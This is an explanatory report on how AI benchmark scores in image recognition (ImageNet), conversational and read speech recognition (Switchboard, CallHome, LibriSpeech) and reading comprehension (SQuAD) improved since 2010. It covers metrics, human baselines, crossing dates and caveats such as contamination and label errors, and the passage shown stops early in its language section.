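# Progress on AI benchmarks in image recognition, speech and language since 2010, and when human scores were passed

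## What benchmark scores and human baselines measure

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. A benchmark might contain 100,000 photographs and count how many of them a program names correctly. Because the items and the rule stay the same, scores from different years are comparable. At the start of the 2010s, programs for recognising images, transcribing conversation and understanding text made far more errors than people do. The best programs scored higher than the people who took the same tests on photographs in 2015, on telephone conversations in 2016 and on questions about short passages of text in 2018. What those results mean depends on how each test counts errors and on who the people were.

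The ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2010, split its images into training, validation and test sets, as is usual for benchmarks. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a collection of photographs from the web, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. From 2012 to 2014, competitors trained their systems on 1,281,167 labelled images and used another 50,000 to check them during development. The test set had 100,000 images, and the organisers kept its labels secret. Competitors submitted their systems' guesses and learned the results when the competition closed. The labels were secret because a system that has seen the answers can store them, and its score would then not measure how well it does on new pictures.

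Most record-setting systems since 2012 have been neural networks, which are programs that pass their input through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in those layers, called parameters, until the outputs fit the training examples. A transformer is a neural network that splits its input into small pieces, called tokens, and at every layer updates each one using information from the others. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. During pre-training, a language model learns by predicting words in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples with correct answers, to fit the model to a particular task.

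Pre-training has made it harder to keep training data and test data separate. A team that entered ImageNet in 2012 knew which pictures its system had learned from. A language model learns from a large part of the public web, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers, an overlap known as contamination.

A benchmark's record curve shows the best score published up to each date, so it never gets worse. It tracks only the leading system, not typical ones, and it moves only when someone tries the benchmark and publishes a better score. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) sorts these curves by shape into those that grow continuously (including ImageNet's), those that level off, and those that stay flat for a long time and then jump. A flat stretch may therefore mean that a test has nothing left to measure, or only that nobody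 has yet found a better method.

### The metrics

Accuracy is the share of items that a system gets right, and the error rate is the share it gets wrong. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options gives a score of 25 percent, so the informative part of the scale starts there.

A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, and a system cannot know which of the two was chosen as the label. The ImageNet organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image and accepted the answer if any of them matched. Top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five guesses matches the label. Top-1 error counts only the system's most confident guess, so it is never lower than the same system's top-5 error. Russakovsky and colleagues found that both measures put the entries in the same order, and from 2012 the challenge used top-5 alone.

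For speech the standard metric is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the system's transcript with a reference transcript and finds the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions that turns one into the other. WER is that number divided by the number of words in the reference. Take a ten-word sentence:

- Reference: *the last train to the coast leaves at half nine*
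- System: *the last rain to the coast it leaves at nine*

The system substituted "rain" for "train", inserted "it" and deleted "half". Three errors over ten words make a word error rate (WER) of 30 percent. The three errors count equally, although the extra "it" is harmless and the missing "half" would make someone arrive at the station thirty minutes early. Because insertions count, a very bad transcript can have a WER above 100 percent.

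Reading comprehension benchmarks commonly use two metrics, exact match and F1. *SQuAD* (Stanford Question Answering Dataset), by Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), presented 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles, in which every answer is a stretch of words from the accompanying paragraph. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the system's answer matches a reference answer word for word, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. If the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough", the exact match score is 0. For F1, both of the system's words are in the reference (precision 2/2 = 1), and they cover two of its four words, ignoring "the" (recall 2/4 = 0.5). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. The benchmark's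 score is the average over all questions, using the highest-scoring reference answer for each.

The choice of metric changes the human score on SQuAD's test questions by almost ten points, from 77.0 percent on exact match to 86.8 on F1. The people who answered the questions lost points mostly because they disagreed about how many words to include, as in the monsoon example.

### How the scale changes the apparent pace

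If one system improves from 90 to 95 percent accuracy and another from 98 to 99, both halve their errors, the first from 10 per hundred items to 5 and the second from 2 to 1. Someone correcting the output by hand saves half the work in either case, even though the first gain is five times as large in percentage points.

Progress on a benchmark can look different depending on whether a chart shows accuracy or error rate. If the error rate starts at 20 percent and halves every two years, accuracy rises from 80 percent to 90, 95, 97.5 and then 98.75 percent. Progress appears to slow on a plot of accuracy, but the error rate forms a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic axis.

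Error rates, by contrast, obscure improvement at the bottom of the scale. A rise from 5 to 10 percent accuracy doubles the number of right answers but hardly changes the number of wrong ones. Log-odds are symmetric, so equal changes at the two ends of the scale count equally. For a score *p*, written as a fraction, the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). They rise by about 0.75 between 90 percent, where they are ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, and 95 percent, where they are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. They rise by the same amount from 5 to 10 percent, and by nearly as much, 0.70, from 98 to 99 percent. Many record scores plotted over time roughly form an S, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. If the S is a logistic curve, log-odds turn it into a straight line, which is easier to compare with others or to extend. This assumes that 100 percent is attainable. If mistakes in the answer key limit every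 system to 97 percent, the line flattens as scores approach that limit.

Some charts rescale scores relative to human performance. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* sets the human score at 0 and the initial AI score on each benchmark at −100. This lets very different tests share one chart, but the size of a unit depends on the first system's score. On SQuAD, where the human F1 is 91.2, one extra F1 point moves the curve by 2.5 units if the starting point is the 51.0 of the simple model that SQuAD's makers built, and by 4.3 units if it is 67.75, the best score two months later.

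### Human baselines and crossing dates

A human baseline is the score that a particular person or group obtained on a benchmark under stated conditions. ImageNet's best-known baseline comes from one trained annotator. The usual baseline for telephone speech comes from professional transcribers doing their ordinary work, and SQuAD's comes from crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks.

A benchmark's crossing date is when a published system score first exceeded the human baseline, and its crossing time is the time from the benchmark's release to that date. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) puts SQuAD's crossing in September 2018, when a system passed a human F1 score of 91.22, and counts 25 months from a first score in August 2016. SQuAD was released in June 2016, so its crossing time is 27 months. On SQuAD 2.0, a harder version that includes unanswerable questions, a system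 passed the human baseline after 10 months.

Any weakness in the human baseline affects both quantities. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) also gives a human F1 of 91.2 for SQuAD, more than four points above the 86.8 in the original paper, and improving systems would pass the lower score sooner. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a competing dataset, measured people on SQuAD by a different method and found a score of 80.7, whereas SQuAD's makers had reported 90.5 on their development set (the equivalent of ImageNet's validation images). The strongest published system at the time scored 77.8, which was about 3 or 13 points below people, depending on which of these two human scores is used.

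### Four events that are easy to confuse

Passing a human baseline is the weakest of the four. It means that a system scored better than people on a particular test, sometimes by very little. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) announced in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that Microsoft's system had matched people. On one set of telephone calls, the system's error rate was 5.8 percent and the transcribers' was 5.9 percent.

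A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near its ceiling and it can no longer distinguish between them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) propose a numerical index of saturation and argue that human-level scores do not imply it, since systems well above the human baseline may still differ measurably. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top systems are indistinguishable but score far below the ceiling, and a new method might still separate them. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, is now saturated. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several leading models have passed 90 percent, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report a score on it. The missing scores also suggest saturation, though developers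 can have other reasons for leaving a test out.

The label ceiling is the highest score a faultless system could get, given the errors in the answer key. If 3 labels in 100 are wrong, a system that is always right scores 97, and one that scores 99 must be reproducing some of the key's mistakes. Russakovsky and colleagues found only 5 wrong labels in 1,500 ImageNet test images, but *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) casts doubt on that low count. For nearly 40 percent of the images it examined, annotators chose some other label at least as often as the official one. The problem is worse for conversational speech, because the only answer key is what human listeners write down, as *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out, and listeners differ. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which extremely careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1 to 4.5 percent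 of words. A system with a much lower error rate is probably matching, at least in part, the habits of whoever wrote the reference transcript.

No benchmark score establishes that a system has mastered a task outside the test, though readers tend to take "better than humans" to mean this. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), the first paper to claim a result past the human figure on ImageNet, warned that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general. The test asks for one of 1,000 fixed categories, and people made some of their errors because they did not know a category existed. SQuAD supplies the paragraph that contains the answer, whereas most people with a question have to find that paragraph first. Even a small change in material can greatly affect scores. The error rates of both Microsoft's speech recognition system and the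 transcribers were roughly twice as high on calls between friends and relatives as on calls between strangers with a set topic.

Published score records show how fast the best AI results improved and when they passed a given human score. Studies of the people who took the tests address whether that score fairly represents human performance. Researchers have also rebuilt some benchmarks with new items or corrected the answer keys, and their results show how much of a gain was real. Comparing many benchmarks can show whether the time AI takes to reach human scores has shortened, or whether progress has sped up overall, which a single benchmark's curve cannot show. Research on computing power, data and algorithms is needed to explain the gains. Many forecast dates have passed, so researchers can also compare the forecasts with actual results to judge how well people understood the trends at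 the time.

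## The image recognition record

The ImageNet challenge ran every year from 2010 to 2017, and its winning scores are the main record of how fast image recognition improved in those years. The organisers modelled it on PASCAL VOC, an earlier yearly competition that had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. Russakovsky and colleagues count 1,000 categories and 1,461,406 images in that year's ImageNet challenge. Many of the ImageNet categories are narrow, including dozens of dog breeds.

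In 2010 the winning system missed the correct label on 28.2 percent of the test images, even with five guesses for each. The 2017 winner missed it on 2.3 percent. The table gives the winning top-5 error for each year, counting only systems trained on the images the organisers supplied. The errors up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the 2015 error and the number of entries to all the challenge's tasks. The last two errors come from ImageNet's official results.

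| Year | Winner | Top-5 error (%) | Fall from previous year | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2 | – | 35 |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8 | 9% | 15 |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4 | 36% | 29 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 | 29% | 81 |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7 | 43% | 123 |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | 3.6 | 46% | 157 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0 | 17% | 172 |
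| 2017 | Momenta and Oxford (WMW) | 2.3 | 25% | 115 |

The error rate fell from 28.2 to 2.25 percent in seven years, an average of 3.7 percentage points a year. Few single years were close to that average. The rate fell by 9.4 points in 2012 and by 0.6 in 2016. A constant proportional fall of about 30 percent a year, which halves the error rate roughly every 23 months, describes the series better.

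AlexNet, the Toronto team's neural network, was far ahead of the earlier pace. If the error had kept falling by 8.5 percent a year, as it did from 2010 to 2011, the 2012 winner would have scored about 23.6 percent. AlexNet scored 16.4, a level that the old pace would not have reached until about 2016. (Histories often quote 15.3 percent, which the team achieved with additional training images.)

However, a trend drawn through two points is weak evidence, and the organisers changed part of the category list in both 2011 and 2012. Comparing systems on the same images avoids these problems. On the 2012 test images, AlexNet made 37 percent fewer errors than the runner-up, which used older methods and had an error rate of 26.2 percent. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) also reports a test on the 2010 images, where the original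 winner had an error rate of 28.2 percent. One version of the abstract gives AlexNet's error rate as 18.9 percent and another gives 17.0 percent, which means 33 or 40 percent fewer errors than the 2010 winner.

The error rate fell by the most percentage points in 2012, but the proportional falls in 2014 and 2015 were each larger. The rate fell by an average of 39 percent a year between 2011 and 2015, so 2012 looks more like the start of a period of faster progress than a single jump.

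### AlexNet, depth and residual connections

Before 2012, researchers hand-designed the procedures that turned a picture into a list of features, such as the directions of edges around many points. Only the last stage, which assigned those lists to categories, learned from labelled examples. AlexNet also learned the features from those examples.

It was a convolutional neural network. Krizhevsky and colleagues explain that each unit in a layer of such a network applies the same small filter to a different part of the input. A filter that has learned to detect a curved edge in one corner of a picture can therefore detect it anywhere, and the network needs far fewer parameters than if it learned each position separately. Later layers combine the filters' responses into larger patterns.

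Convolutional networks had existed since the 1980s, but AlexNet, with 60 million parameters, was much larger than the early ones. Its developers trained it on 1.2 million images for five to six days, using two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. They also used dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any few of them. In the following year's ImageNet competition, most entries used deep convolutional networks.

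Researchers then built networks with more layers. One leading entry in 2014 had up to 19 layers with adjustable parameters, compared with AlexNet's eight. GoogLeNet, that year's winner, included layers that compressed the data passing through it, which let it be deeper and wider without much more computation.

Adding layers made networks harder to train. If each layer multiplies the size of the signal passing through it by 0.9, about 4 percent of the signal remains after 30 layers, and the early layers learn almost nothing. If the factor is 1.1, the signal grows more than seventeenfold. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* derived starting values for the parameters that keep the signal at roughly the same size. A 30-layer network trained successfully with these values, but its top-5 error was 16.6 percent, against 13.3 percent for a similar network with 14 layers. The Microsoft researchers therefore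 made their best network wider instead of deeper.

Later in 2015 the same group overcame this limit with residual connections. A residual connection carries the input of a few layers around them and adds it to their output. If the layers turn an input *x* into *F*(*x*), the next part of the network receives *F*(*x*) + *x*. Layers that aren't needed can keep *F*(*x*) close to zero, which leaves the input nearly unchanged, so adding layers is less likely to make the network worse. The resulting network, ResNet, had more than 100 layers and won the 2015 challenge with 3.6 percent error. The 2017 winner added small components that strengthen or weaken each group of features depending on the image.

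The table does not show how much each idea contributed, because winning teams usually changed several things at once and also had faster hardware each year.

### The crossing in 2015

The first published score better than the human baseline came in February 2015, between two challenges. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a top-5 error of 4.94 percent on the 100,000 test images, compared with 5.1 percent for the trained annotator. The challenge's server calculated the system's score because the labels were still secret.

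The researchers got this score by combining the outputs of six networks. Their best single network had an error of 5.71 percent on the validation images, worse than the annotator's score.

The margin was also only 0.16 percentage points, equivalent to two or three of the 1,500 images the annotator labelled. With a sample of that size, chance alone makes the 5.1 percent uncertain by about 1.1 points in either direction, so the February 2015 result is better read as a tie. ResNet's 3.6 percent, later the same year, is below that whole range and is much stronger evidence that a system had passed this annotator.

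The date when machines passed the human score shifts by years if a different human baseline is used. A second annotator, who had practised less, had an error of 12.0 percent. Clarifai had already beaten that in 2013, with 11.7 percent. Russakovsky and colleagues also estimated an error of 2.4 percent for the two annotators together, counting an image as correct if either of them got it right. No winning entry did better than that until 2017. The 12.0 and 2.4 percent figures come from fewer than 300 images, so they are rougher than the 5.1 percent.

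*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* cautioned against concluding from its result that computers see better than people in general. Knowing the names of many species helps a great deal on ImageNet, but it is a small part of what people use vision for. The system correctly named a coucal, a komondor and a yellow lady's slipper, which most people would call a bird, a dog and a flower. It made no errors in 113 of the 1,000 categories. Yet it failed on 49 percent of the letter openers and 38 percent of the spotlights, some of which are easy for people.

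### Why top-1 accuracy flattened

By 2017 top-5 error was so low that it had little room to improve, and researchers still using ImageNet mostly compared top-1 accuracy. The better of AlexNet's two published top-1 results was 62.5 percent, on the 2010 test images. Microsoft's best single network reached 78.4 percent on the 2012 validation images in February 2015, and the best published systems reached about 91 percent by 2022. AlexNet's figure comes from a different set of images, so the comparison is approximate.

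Accuracy rose by 16 percentage points in less than two and a half years, then by about 13 points in the next seven. Part of this slowdown comes from the percentage scale, which leaves less room for gains as accuracy nears 100%, but the log-odds of a correct answer also rose more slowly, by about 0.14 a year compared with about 0.32 before.

The labels are a likely reason, because a system with only one guess gets no credit for naming an object that is in the picture but isn't the one in the official label. It can improve its guesses by learning which objects are usually labelled, without getting better at recognising them. Researchers have relabelled the images to find out how much of the remaining error comes from the labels.

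Researchers may also have shifted their effort elsewhere. The organisers ended the ImageNet competition after 2017, when 29 of the 38 teams had more than 95 percent accuracy. Further gains on ImageNet then drew less attention than they had in 2012.

### Harder tests of vision

The challenge had already added tasks that require more than naming an object. In localisation, introduced in 2011, a system must also draw a box around the object. The winning error rate fell from 42.5 percent in 2011 to 25.3 percent in 2014, a much slower improvement than in classification. It then dropped to 9 percent in 2015 and 6.2 percent in 2017.

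The gap between classification and localisation accuracy suggests that systems got some labels right by using the surroundings. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result for each category from any entry between 2012 and 2014, and compared objects by real-world size. For very large objects, such as boathouses and mosques, classification accuracy was 96.4 percent, but localisation accuracy was only 73.4 percent, the lowest of any size group. They concluded that these objects tend to appear against distinctive backgrounds, which help a system label the image without locating the object.

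Detection, added in 2013, requires a system to find every object from 200 categories. A predicted box generally counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the total area the two cover. The score, mean average precision, is higher when a system finds more of the objects and draws fewer false boxes. Park and colleagues show that the winning score rose from 23 percent in 2013 to 73 percent in 2017. The organisers enlarged the training set in 2014, so part of the gain from 2013 to 2014 came from more data. On a similar task with video, the winning score in 2017 was 82 percent, but only 64 percent when systems also had to follow each object from frame to frame.

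The organisers tested people only on classification, so there is no human figure for these scores and no date when systems passed it. The scores do show that systems still had considerable trouble finding everything in a scene in 2017, when their classification error was less than half the human figure.

Other researchers began to test vision through language. Visual question answering (VQA) benchmarks pair a picture with a question in ordinary words, such as how many people are wearing hats. MMMU, released in 2023, consists of college-level questions with charts, diagrams, maps or other images. The questions vary too much to be answered from one fixed list of categories. The scores are harder to interpret as a measure of vision, however, because a system can fail an MMMU question about a circuit diagram by misreading the diagram or by lacking the necessary physics knowledge. Better knowledge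 or reasoning can also raise a score without any improvement in vision. Systems can also guess the answers to some questions from the wording alone.

### What a record of winners leaves out

Many teams were far behind the winners. In 2014, when GoogLeNet had an error rate of 6.7 percent, several other teams had error rates between 16 and 18 percent, about the same as AlexNet's two years earlier. One team had an error rate of 99.5 percent, the rate a program would get by picking five of the 1,000 categories at random.

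The number of entries to the challenge also rose, from 15 in 2011 to 172 in 2016. The best of 172 entries will usually beat the best of 15 even if the methods are equally good, so some of the improvement after 2012 may be due to the larger number of entries. The small improvement in 2011 may also be partly due to the low number of entries that year. We cannot separate these effects from better methods using the record, but a larger field alone could hardly explain a fall in the error rate from 26 percent to 3 percent.

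Teams also used very different amounts of computing to train their entries, which a table of error rates does not show. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GPUs, or about 11 GPU-days. The largest network in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* trained for three to four weeks on eight newer GPUs, or roughly 170 to 220 GPU-days, and it was only one of the six networks that together produced the 4.94 percent error rate.

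Selective reporting is also a problem, because each team could submit several versions and the record keeps only the best. In 2017 the winning team's five entries scored between 2.25 and 2.27 percent, so picking the best one made almost no difference. It mattered more in 2016, when the contest was close. In ImageNet's published results for that year, a team called ResNeXt had an error of 3.12 percent with one combination of networks, and 3.03 percent after adjusting the weight of each network to suit the validation images. The adjustment moved the team from third place to second, 0.04 percentage points behind the winner. Differences this small are weak evidence that one system recognises images better than another.

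The secret test labels at least prevented teams from adjusting their systems directly to the answers. Top-1 results published outside the challenge have less protection, because they normally use the validation images, whose labels are public. A researcher can try many settings on those images and report only the best result. Failed ideas often go unpublished, so the record also doesn't show how many attempts each improvement took.

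## The speech recognition record

The speech recognition record for the 2010s comes mainly from research papers, because the field had no equivalent of ImageNet's yearly competition. Most papers on conversational speech use the same American telephone calls, from a 2000 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ImageNet's test labels are secret, but researchers can get the reference transcripts for these calls. This lets them score their own systems, but they can also fit those systems to the test, deliberately or not.

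The test has two parts. In Switchboard, pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic. In CallHome, friends and relatives talk about anything they like, more casually and sometimes with several people at one end of the line. Each part has 40 speakers and a little over 21,000 words. According to *Deep Speech* (2014), some researchers consider Switchboard easy and CallHome hard, and often report new results only on Switchboard.

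### Telephone calls from 1995 to 2021

*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) reports a word error rate of 43 percent for a strong 1995 system on Switchboard calls, 19.3 percent for Cambridge University in 2000 and 15.2 percent for IBM in 2004. These scores come from different evaluations, so they are only a rough guide to the pace of progress. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a plateau at around 15 percent in the mid-2000s.

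In 2011 Microsoft researchers showed that deep neural networks made far fewer errors on these calls than the older statistical models. By 2015 several groups could reach error rates of 12 to 14 percent with much simpler systems than IBM's 2004 system. The table shows the main steps after that, all on the test set from 2000.

| Date | Group | Switchboard WER (%) | CallHome WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
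| 2014 | IBM | 10.4 | 19.1 |
| May 2015 | IBM | 8.0 | 14.1 |
| 2016 | IBM | 6.6 | 12.2 |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5 | 10.3 |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1 | – |
| May 2021 | IBM | 4.3 | 6.8 |

*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports the March 2017 scores, and *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) reports the May 2021 scores. Microsoft did not publish a CallHome score with its August 2017 result.

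On Switchboard, the error rate fell by about 18 percent a year between May 2015 and August 2017, but by only 4 or 5 percent a year from then until May 2021. Progress on CallHome slowed less. Its error rate fell by 34 percent from March 2017 to May 2021, while Switchboard's fell by 22 percent, probably in part because Switchboard had little real error left to remove. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) corrected the reference transcripts and changed some scoring rules in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, and the error rate of the system that had scored 4.3 percent dropped to 2.3 percent.

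### What acoustic and language models do

Most of the systems in the table split the work between two kinds of model. An acoustic model takes short slices of sound, typically 25 milliseconds long, and estimates how well each slice fits each possible speech sound. A pronunciation dictionary links those sounds to words. A language model estimates how likely a sequence of words is, whatever the recording sounds like. For a recording *a*, the system looks for the word sequence *w* that gives the largest value of

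P(*a*|*w*) × P(*w*)

The acoustic model supplies the first term, the probability of the sound given the words, and the language model supplies the second. "The tide is out" and "the tied is out" sound the same, so only the language model can separate them, because the second sentence is very unlikely.

Deep networks first improved the acoustic model. Researchers then moved to convolutional networks, adapted from image recognition, and to LSTMs, which process sound in order and keep a memory of what came before. In early tests on Switchboard for their October 2016 system, Xiong and colleagues measured an error rate of 13.4 percent with a plain deep network and 10.4 percent with a convolutional network that took in a longer stretch of sound. Giving the convolutional network a numerical summary of the speaker's voice lowered the rate to 9.3 percent. Training it to get whole sequences of sounds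 right, instead of each slice separately, lowered the rate further to 8.5 percent.

Better language models helped about as much. Older models, called n-gram models, predict a word from the previous few words, usually three. Neural language models can use everything said earlier in the sentence. Microsoft's system first produced up to 500 candidate transcripts of each utterance with an n-gram model, then reranked them with neural models. With one acoustic model, this reranking lowered the error rate from 8.6 to 6.6 percent. Similar changes lowered the error rate of IBM's 2017 system from 6.7 to 5.5 percent.

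Like the ImageNet teams, the record systems combined several models. *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported a word error rate of 6.9 percent for the best single system and 6.2 percent for the combination, a month before Microsoft announced 5.8 percent.

By 2017 some sophisticated additions to speech recognition systems barely lowered their error rates. Microsoft researchers built a language model that used the whole preceding conversation, and it was much better at predicting the next word in a correct transcript. But in one test it lowered the error rate only from 6.8 to 6.7 percent, partly because the system had to rely on its own imperfect transcript of what came before. The last step in the August 2017 system lowered the error rate from 5.2 to 5.1 percent by penalizing the system for writing "uh-huh" too often, since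 it tended to confuse "uh-huh" with "uh".

More training data helped too, especially on CallHome. When Microsoft trained one of its 2016 networks on about 2,000 hours of calls instead of 300, the error rate fell by 14 percent on Switchboard and by 26 percent on CallHome. Methods also improved a great deal. In 2021, IBM's best system trained on 300 hours scored 5.0 percent on Switchboard, slightly better than Microsoft's 2017 system trained on 2,000.

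### When systems passed the human scores

Microsoft's human scores came from routine transcription work. IBM's partner Appen later had people listen to the same calls several times, and a senior transcriber checked the results. The best of these transcripts had far fewer errors than Microsoft's, which changes the dates when speech recognition systems passed human scores.

| Test | Human WER (%) | First system score below it |
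|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 5.9 (Microsoft) | October 2016 |
| Switchboard | 5.1 (IBM) | probably 2018 |
| Switchboard | 4 (older estimate) | not by May 2021 |
| CallHome | 11.3 (Microsoft) | October 2016 |
| CallHome | 6.8 (IBM) | not by May 2021 |

In October 2016, a speech recognition system narrowly beat human transcribers on Switchboard. In one version of the paper reporting the result, both error rates round to 5.9 percent, and the system made about a dozen fewer errors than the transcribers in more than 21,000 words. The margin on CallHome was also small.

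IBM's 2017 system had error rates of 5.5 percent on Switchboard and 10.3 percent on CallHome, and neither beat IBM's own human scores. Saon and colleagues concluded that machines had not yet matched people on Switchboard and were a long way from doing so on CallHome. Five months later, Microsoft's 5.1 percent on Switchboard only tied the human score. The table's date of 2018 is inferred from Tüske and colleagues, who say their 5.0 percent result from 300 hours of training data matches that of CAPIO, a system published that year. Their own 4.3 percent is clearly below the human score of 5.1, and their 6.8 percent on CallHome is a tie.

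The 4 percent estimate dates from 1997 and was the usual human figure before Microsoft's test, but Xiong and colleagues traced it to a "personal communication" and could not find the measurement behind it. In May 2015, IBM's researchers cited the estimate and predicted that machines would reach human accuracy within a decade. Microsoft announced parity 17 months later, using a human baseline almost two points higher than the one IBM had cited.

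Switchboard also makes systems look better than they would on calls from new speakers. Of the 40 people in the test, 36 also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight other conversations. IBM's 2017 system had an error rate of 5.5 percent on this test, but averaged about 8 percent over six sets of telephone calls. Tüske and colleagues give the same overlap as one reason their system beat people on Switchboard, and add that they had tuned some of its settings on the test calls. Their system still made more errors than people on three other sets of calls. Its error rate was 5.2 percent on one, compared with 4.7 for people, and 6.3 percent on another, compared with 6.0. On the third, people had an error rate of 4.5 percent and the system had 5.9 or 7.2, depending on which collection the calls came from.

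### Read speech and training on web audio

Speech recognition systems passed human scores on read speech earlier than on conversation. Read speech has fewer hesitations and half-finished sentences, and the text being read serves as the reference transcript. LibriSpeech, a widely used benchmark for read speech, consists of audiobook recordings.

The developers of Deep Speech 2 compared the system with crowdworkers in 2015. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* reports that the system had error rates of 3.60 and 4.98 percent on two sets of *Wall Street Journal* articles, against 5.03 and 8.08 percent for the crowdworkers. On LibriSpeech the margin was smaller, 5.33 against 5.83 percent. The crowdworkers were not professional transcribers, so they were a lower standard than the one used in the comparisons on telephone calls.

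Deep Speech 2 was an end-to-end system, in which a single neural network turned sound into text without a separate acoustic model or pronunciation dictionary. Later end-to-end systems used attention, which lets a network select the parts of the recording most relevant to the next piece of text. The conformer, which combines the transformer's attention with convolution, then set new records on read speech.

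IBM's 2021 results on Switchboard show that a single conformer network can do much of what earlier systems needed a separate language model to do. Trained on 2,000 hours of speech, the network had an error rate of 4.7 percent by itself and 4.5 percent with external language models, a difference of 0.2 points. In Microsoft's 2016 system, neural language models had lowered the error rate by two points.

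End-to-end networks need a lot of transcribed speech, and careful transcription is expensive. OpenAI avoided much of that cost by training Whisper, released in 2022, on hundreds of thousands of hours of audio that already had matching text on the web. The Switchboard systems had learned mostly from calls collected in the same way as the test calls. Whisper's training data covered many more kinds of recording, so OpenAI could test the model on a benchmark without first training it on that benchmark's examples. However, outsiders cannot easily check whether such a large collection includes a particular test recording.

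### Scores outside the standard tests

Commercial services did much worse on Switchboard than the record suggests. Faria and colleagues tested systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM in early 2022. Measured against the original reference transcripts, the systems had error rates of 8.3 to 12.4 percent. Microsoft's service scored 8.6 percent, more than four years after the company's researchers had reported 5.1 percent.

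This gap has several causes. Research systems normally receive the calls already cut into short utterances, but the commercial services had to process each side of a five-minute conversation as one file. With corrected transcripts, Google's error rate was 6.4 percent on whole files and 5.1 percent on recordings cut up beforehand. Google's service also leaves out "uh-huh" by design, as many customers would prefer, but the standard scoring rules count each omission as an error.

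*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav and colleagues, 2025) runs automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems through the same scoring code to make comparisons fairer. By 27 March 2026 the leaderboard covered 12 datasets and 86 models from 26 organisations, including both open models and commercial services. It has separate tests for long recordings and for German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. According to *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind claims of record results, the leaderboard's makers wanted to address the saturation of tests on short English recordings. The leaderboard also reports speed, because a slightly more accurate model may be too slow for live captions.

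Srivastav and colleagues argue from earlier comparisons that no model is best at everything, and that neither one dataset nor WER alone is enough to judge a system. In the CallHome results from October 2016, for example, the system and the transcribers had almost the same WER, but the system replaced 6.5 percent of the words with wrong ones, against 4.1 percent for people. People left out more words than the system did. Readers may notice a gap and check the recording, but they can easily miss a plausible wrong word.

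*Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* tested five recent systems on non-native speakers whose first language was Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Spanish or Vietnamese. It used the match error rate, which resembles WER but adds insertions to the denominator, so it cannot exceed 100 percent. On sentences read aloud by 24 people, Whisper averaged 5.4 percent and AssemblyAI 5.6 percent. When 22 of them told a story in their own words, the best system, RevAI, averaged 6.3 percent.

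These results are close to the human error rates on Switchboard and LibriSpeech, but those rates came from different recordings, so the comparison doesn't show that the systems understood these speakers as well as people would. Other studies have found higher error rates for accented speech. The speakers recorded their sentences and stories in a laboratory, and Switchboard has a separate audio channel for each caller. Neither set of recordings tests whether a system can follow several people talking over one another into a single microphone, or pick out a voice in a noisy room.

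## The language record, from reading comprehension to expert exams

Language understanding tests changed more than image or speech tests, and so did the way researchers prepared systems for them. Until about 2020, teams usually fine-tuned a separate copy of a system for each test, often on thousands of practice examples. Since then, they have mostly given one general model the questions with little or no practice, so a score of 90 percent in 2018 is not directly comparable to the same score in 2026.

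### SQuAD and the first claims to beat people

One of SQuAD's sample questions is what causes precipitation to fall. In the accompanying paragraph, precipitation "falls under gravity", so the correct answer is "gravity". To find it, a system has to work out that "under" introduces a cause.

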